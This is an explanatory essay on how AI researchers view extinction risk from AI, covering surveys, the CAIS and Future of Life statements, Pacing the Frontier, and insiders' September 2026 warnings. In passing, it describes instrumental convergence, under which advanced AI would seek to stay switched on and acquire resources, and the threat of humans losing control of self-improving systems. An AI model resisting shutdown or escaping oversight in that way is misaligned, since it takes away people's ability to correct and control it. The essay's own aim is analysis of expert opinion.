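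### What worries researchers most

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all this. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 people who had recently written AI preprints, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, with up to three categories per answer.

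| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

"Alignment and control" covers worries about whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control, so some of those answers may concern the same danger. Even together, the last two rows total at most 7.4%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the survey "suggests not".

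That conclusion does not follow, because a person can be concerned about something that is not their greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction, and is almost certain that AI will flood the next election with false news, may truthfully say that misinformation worries her most. If every researcher thought this way, the UCL team would have found nobody naming existential risk, while Grace's median would still have been 5%. People often worry most about what is likely, close or within their power to change, even when something else would be worse.

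The 2023 ESPAI contains direct evidence that researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and manipulation of public opinion ranked second, with 79%. Researchers in the two surveys may well have had similar outlooks. The UCL result does refute the idea that extinction is AI researchers' main concern.

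The sample also has weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% of the people they invited finished, compared with 14% for the 2023 ESPAI, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4% of those invited. They offered no payment and wrote only in English, and they acknowledge that the respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

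O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper objection to Grace's survey is that it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they are worth publishing mainly because the survey disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The two teams disagree about which question to ask, but neither treats researchers' numbers as a good measurement of the danger.

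### Whose opinion counts

Most AI researchers do not study safety, as Yampolskiy pointed out. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some idea of how they see the danger. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference. Of the 111 who replied, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best humans.

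Field also tested whether respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence, which predicts that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of it. That doesn't match the paper's detailed results, in which 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it. On either figure, most of these experts were judging the argument that AI is dangerous without knowing one of its main steps.

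Surveys of people who study the danger are prone to bias, since many of them chose the subject because they were already worried. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question was not limited to AI, but 25% is still five times the median for most of the ESPAI questions. The attendees' knowledge may explain some of the gap, but some is surely a selection effect, since a person who had studied the arguments and found them unconvincing would have had little reason to attend.

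In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and other specialists spent months debating with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

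In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress. The superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but were still too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

AI researchers have also made large errors. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the prize problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it only a 30% chance. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month.

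Todd's scores, like Etzioni's poll, concern the pace of AI progress and not its danger, so they do not settle who is right about extinction. Forecasts of extinction also have no track record, because no one would survive to score a correct one. The scores do weaken any low estimate of the risk that depends on superintelligence being far away, but not one like LeCun's, which depends on trust in engineers.

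### Concern and the pace of development

Researchers who see a serious risk do not always want AI to slow down. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In 2024, the UCL researchers asked their respondents whether they agreed that developers should build AI as quickly as possible. About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely both to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and to want AI built as quickly as possible.

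## Signed statements and public warnings, 2023 to 2026

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", along with other dangers to society like pandemics and nuclear war. They had to defend their opinions in public, unlike researchers who answer surveys, whose responses are published as percentages.

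### How CAIS gathered the names

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge University, proposed a single-sentence statement because he thought it would win broader support than a longer letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published such a letter, which called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. People who thought AI was dangerous but a pause unwise could not agree with that letter, but they could sign the CAIS sentence because it names no policy.

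CAIS wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. A worried researcher who expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet. If the colleagues do the same, each takes the others' silence for a lack of concern. Russell had noticed something like this by 2015. He wrote, in a passage that Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex, that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue very seriously.

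The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Hinton and Bengio headed the list, which included chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The musician Grimes was another signatory, though her signature is not evidence of expert opinion.

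Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did LeCun, who worked there. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that he was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners missing. The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who had recently urged the US Senate to regulate it, was also missing. Marcus's case suggests that a missing signature did not always mean support for doing nothing.

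### What Hinton and Bengio added

In 2015 Bengio was on the other side of the debate. He had complained of fear-mongering and written that "we have quite a bit of time", which LeCun cited to support his own lack of urgency. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did.

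Alexander's list had no such converts. He had looked for researchers who had already made strong statements, and some of them had held their views for decades. That left him open to the objection from his commenter Harald K that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI. The objection doesn't work well against Hinton or Bengio, who thought for most of their careers that such machines were remote and changed their minds after seeing what the new systems could do. They also had to admit that their life's work might turn out to be dangerous, which people are reluctant to do.

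Their view of when such machines would arrive changed most clearly, though. The reason to expect trouble from them was much the same as in 2015. Their conversions therefore support the claim that AI was advancing faster than its pioneers had expected more strongly than the claim that people will be unable to control it. LeCun saw the same systems and did not change his mind, and Sutton and Schmidhuber have, if anything, become less worried since 2015. Counting only the researchers who became worried repeats the selection effect that weakened Alexander's list.

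### The 2015 names on the 2023 list

Four of the ten living researchers on Alexander's list (Russell, Legg, McAllester and Omohundro) appear among the signatories that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) displayed for its *Statement on AI Risk* in October 2024. The other six, Moravec, Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Schmidhuber, Sutton and Davison, do not appear. The Hutter who appears there is Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg. CAIS displayed the names in batches, so a later batch may include one of the six.

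All four signatories had said something in 2015 that pointed to danger. Moravec, Hutter and Davison, whose quotations supported only the early arrival of AI, did not sign, as one would expect if Alexander's "and/or" had put two different opinions on one list. Schmidhuber and Sutton had also pointed to danger in 2015, but their later statements make their absence unsurprising. Shanahan's absence is harder to interpret, and he may never have been invited.

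The sceptics also split. Horvitz, whom Alexander had presented as a leading sceptic, signed, but LeCun, Ng, Etzioni and Littman, the four researchers Naam had quoted on Marginal Revolution, are not on the list.

### What a signature shows

A CAIS signature is better evidence of a person's opinion than many of the quotations Alexander had. He had to rely on book blurbs for Moravec and Shanahan, whereas each CAIS signatory personally endorsed a sentence containing the word "extinction". The statement is also narrower than most of the ESPAI questions, which combine extinction with permanent disempowerment.

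The CAIS statement doesn't show how common the opinion is, because nobody outside CAIS knows how many people declined to sign. Its several hundred signatures show that more than a handful of experts are concerned, but a longer list does not solve the problem that Grace described in 2017.

People with very different estimates of the danger could also agree with the sentence. Suppose one signatory puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and another at 50%. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, somewhat more than the number countries officially attributed to COVID-19. The first signatory can therefore rank AI with pandemics as sincerely as the second, though they would probably disagree about whether to keep building it. Altman signed, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, who two months earlier had called for a worldwide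 halt to the kind of training Altman's company was doing.

CAIS headlined its press release with a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which was more than its signatories had agreed to. They had put AI risk on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, and a person can do that without thinking the two equally large.

### Commercial interest and distraction

Critics soon suggested that company leaders had signed for business reasons. One version of this objection is that warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is. The other is that companies that help define the danger can also help write the rules, and may favour rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru complained that the people raising the alarm had themselves poured billions of dollars into the companies.

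A signature is evidence of worry only to the extent that an unworried person in the same position would have been less likely to sign. An unworried chief executive might have had good reasons to sign, which considerably weakens the evidence from Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. This problem is much smaller for the academics, who made up a large part of the list. The first signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, most of whom had no company to promote.

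Some of those professors did have ties to industry. On the CAIS list, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto gave Anthropic as a second affiliation. Dawn Song signed as a Berkeley professor and was a vice-president at Meta by 2026. But Russell had no such employer, and Hinton had just left his. A critic would have to explain their signatures by some other motive, such as a wish for attention, and that would apply equally to academics who make a name by dismissing the danger.

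Other critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and the CAIS press release called it crucial to address present harms too. Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

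Politicians responded to the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. It is fair to ask whether such attention came at the expense of other AI problems, but that question is about priorities, and the answer would not make extinction more or less likely.

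### From warning to slowing down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories again included Hinton and Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The argument from expert concern usually requires people who want caution to show that many experts are worried. Under the statement's first condition, people who want to build superintelligence would instead have to show that most experts are not worried.

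The institute had changed its position. In May 2015 it republished, through Krakovna, Alexander's remark that anyone who demands a ban on AI research is an idiot.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would include ways for each side to check that the others had slowed down.

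The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted a way to slow down in case they needed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, added that a bad implementation "can make things worse".

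The signers included Amodei, Legg, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Zhao's signature is a change, since Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave "common knowledge" as a reason for signing, the same reason CAIS had given for its statement. But the total of 1,386 again includes only people who agreed, and their companies employ many thousands.

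Others wanted to slow down straight away. That same month the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan depends on an international deal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*.

### The warnings of September 2026

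On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers admitted to more fear in private than in the press.

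Many current and former employees of AI companies publicly agreed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts, and Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) added the view of Paul Christiano, who had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Later that month, Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave an estimate in a video for the non-profit Palisade Research. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* described the video. Some of these people gave their own opinions, some reported their colleagues' beliefs, and some did both.

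| Person | Own view | Report about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Neither company is acting responsibly | They believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | "We" earnestly believe that it could |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic | No viable scientific plan yet for self-improving AI | Coxon's worry is common among her peers |
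| Alex Turner, formerly DeepMind | Coxon is right | Many believe they are building something that could kill everyone |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Unsure of the chance of extinction; humanity needs luck to avoid bad outcomes | None |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon | None |
| Neel Nanda, DeepMind | At least 10% chance of extinction | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 10% is a reasonable estimate | None |

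The most alarming claims, in the right-hand column, are also the hardest to check. Coxon was well placed to hear his colleagues' fears, but worried people tend to discuss their worries with others who share them. The people who replied to him were also self-selected. Their agreement shows that he didn't invent the conversations, but not what share of the staff would have said the same.

The word "could" is also vague. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but his own 10% estimate covers the next ten years, while Coxon's claim covers about four, so we can infer little from it about the end of the decade. The three people who gave a number all said about 10%, and a large minority of researchers gave estimates at least that high in the 2023 ESPAI. These estimates don't show that insiders are privately much more afraid than the rest of the field.

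Most of these people were not new to the subject either. Hubinger, Christiano, Nanda and Hinton had all signed the CAIS statement in 2023, and several of the others had jobs in AI safety. They had become blunter and more urgent. Coxon is more interesting because he had worked on making models more capable and gave up his job.

That also makes it hard to explain his warning as a sales pitch. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing" and wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would really do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public, which is a fair question because making a promise is much easier than resigning.

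A few days later, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Connor Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong incentive not to slow down. AI stocks fell that week, which is not what the companies would have hoped for if the warnings were advertisements.

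This does less to weaken the suspicion that companies want to shape regulation, since a chief executive may sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his company. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

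On 28 September a group that included Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper on what would happen if AI took over AI research. They used I. J. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion". Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group estimated AI with expert-level research ability would give one developer a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's progress takes a few weeks.

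A shortage of computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could each prevent this, and they did not claim that it would definitely happen. They argued for preparing anyway, because there might be no time once the process had begun. They asked for compulsory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain AI work.

Not everyone accepted that slowing down was possible or wise. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "we can't pause", because China wouldn't, and falling behind China would be worse than anything else. LeCun continued to dismiss the danger itself. By contrast, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said the companies were exaggerating how much they needed their rivals' agreement before they could act, and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

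### What is left of the 2015 agreement

In 2015 Alexander found that sceptics and believers agreed that human-level AI was nowhere near, that nobody should ban AI research, and that a few bright people should begin preliminary work. The people building the most advanced systems, at least, have abandoned the first view and now say that AI may soon do their own jobs. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios.

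AI researchers no longer all oppose bans. Hinton and Bengio have both called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and it would be odd to dismiss them as people who don't understand the field. That prohibition would still leave most AI research legal, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* stop short of asking for a pause.

The dates largely explain the change. In 2015 almost everyone assumed there would be plenty of time to prepare. McAllester, one of the more worried people on Alexander's list, expected the first general AI to be safe. He thought researchers could experiment on it and so "have time to think further about later more dangerous eras". If AI automates its own development, those eras might follow within months. People who take such a hard takeoff seriously now want governments to help create more time, as well as researchers to use the available time well.
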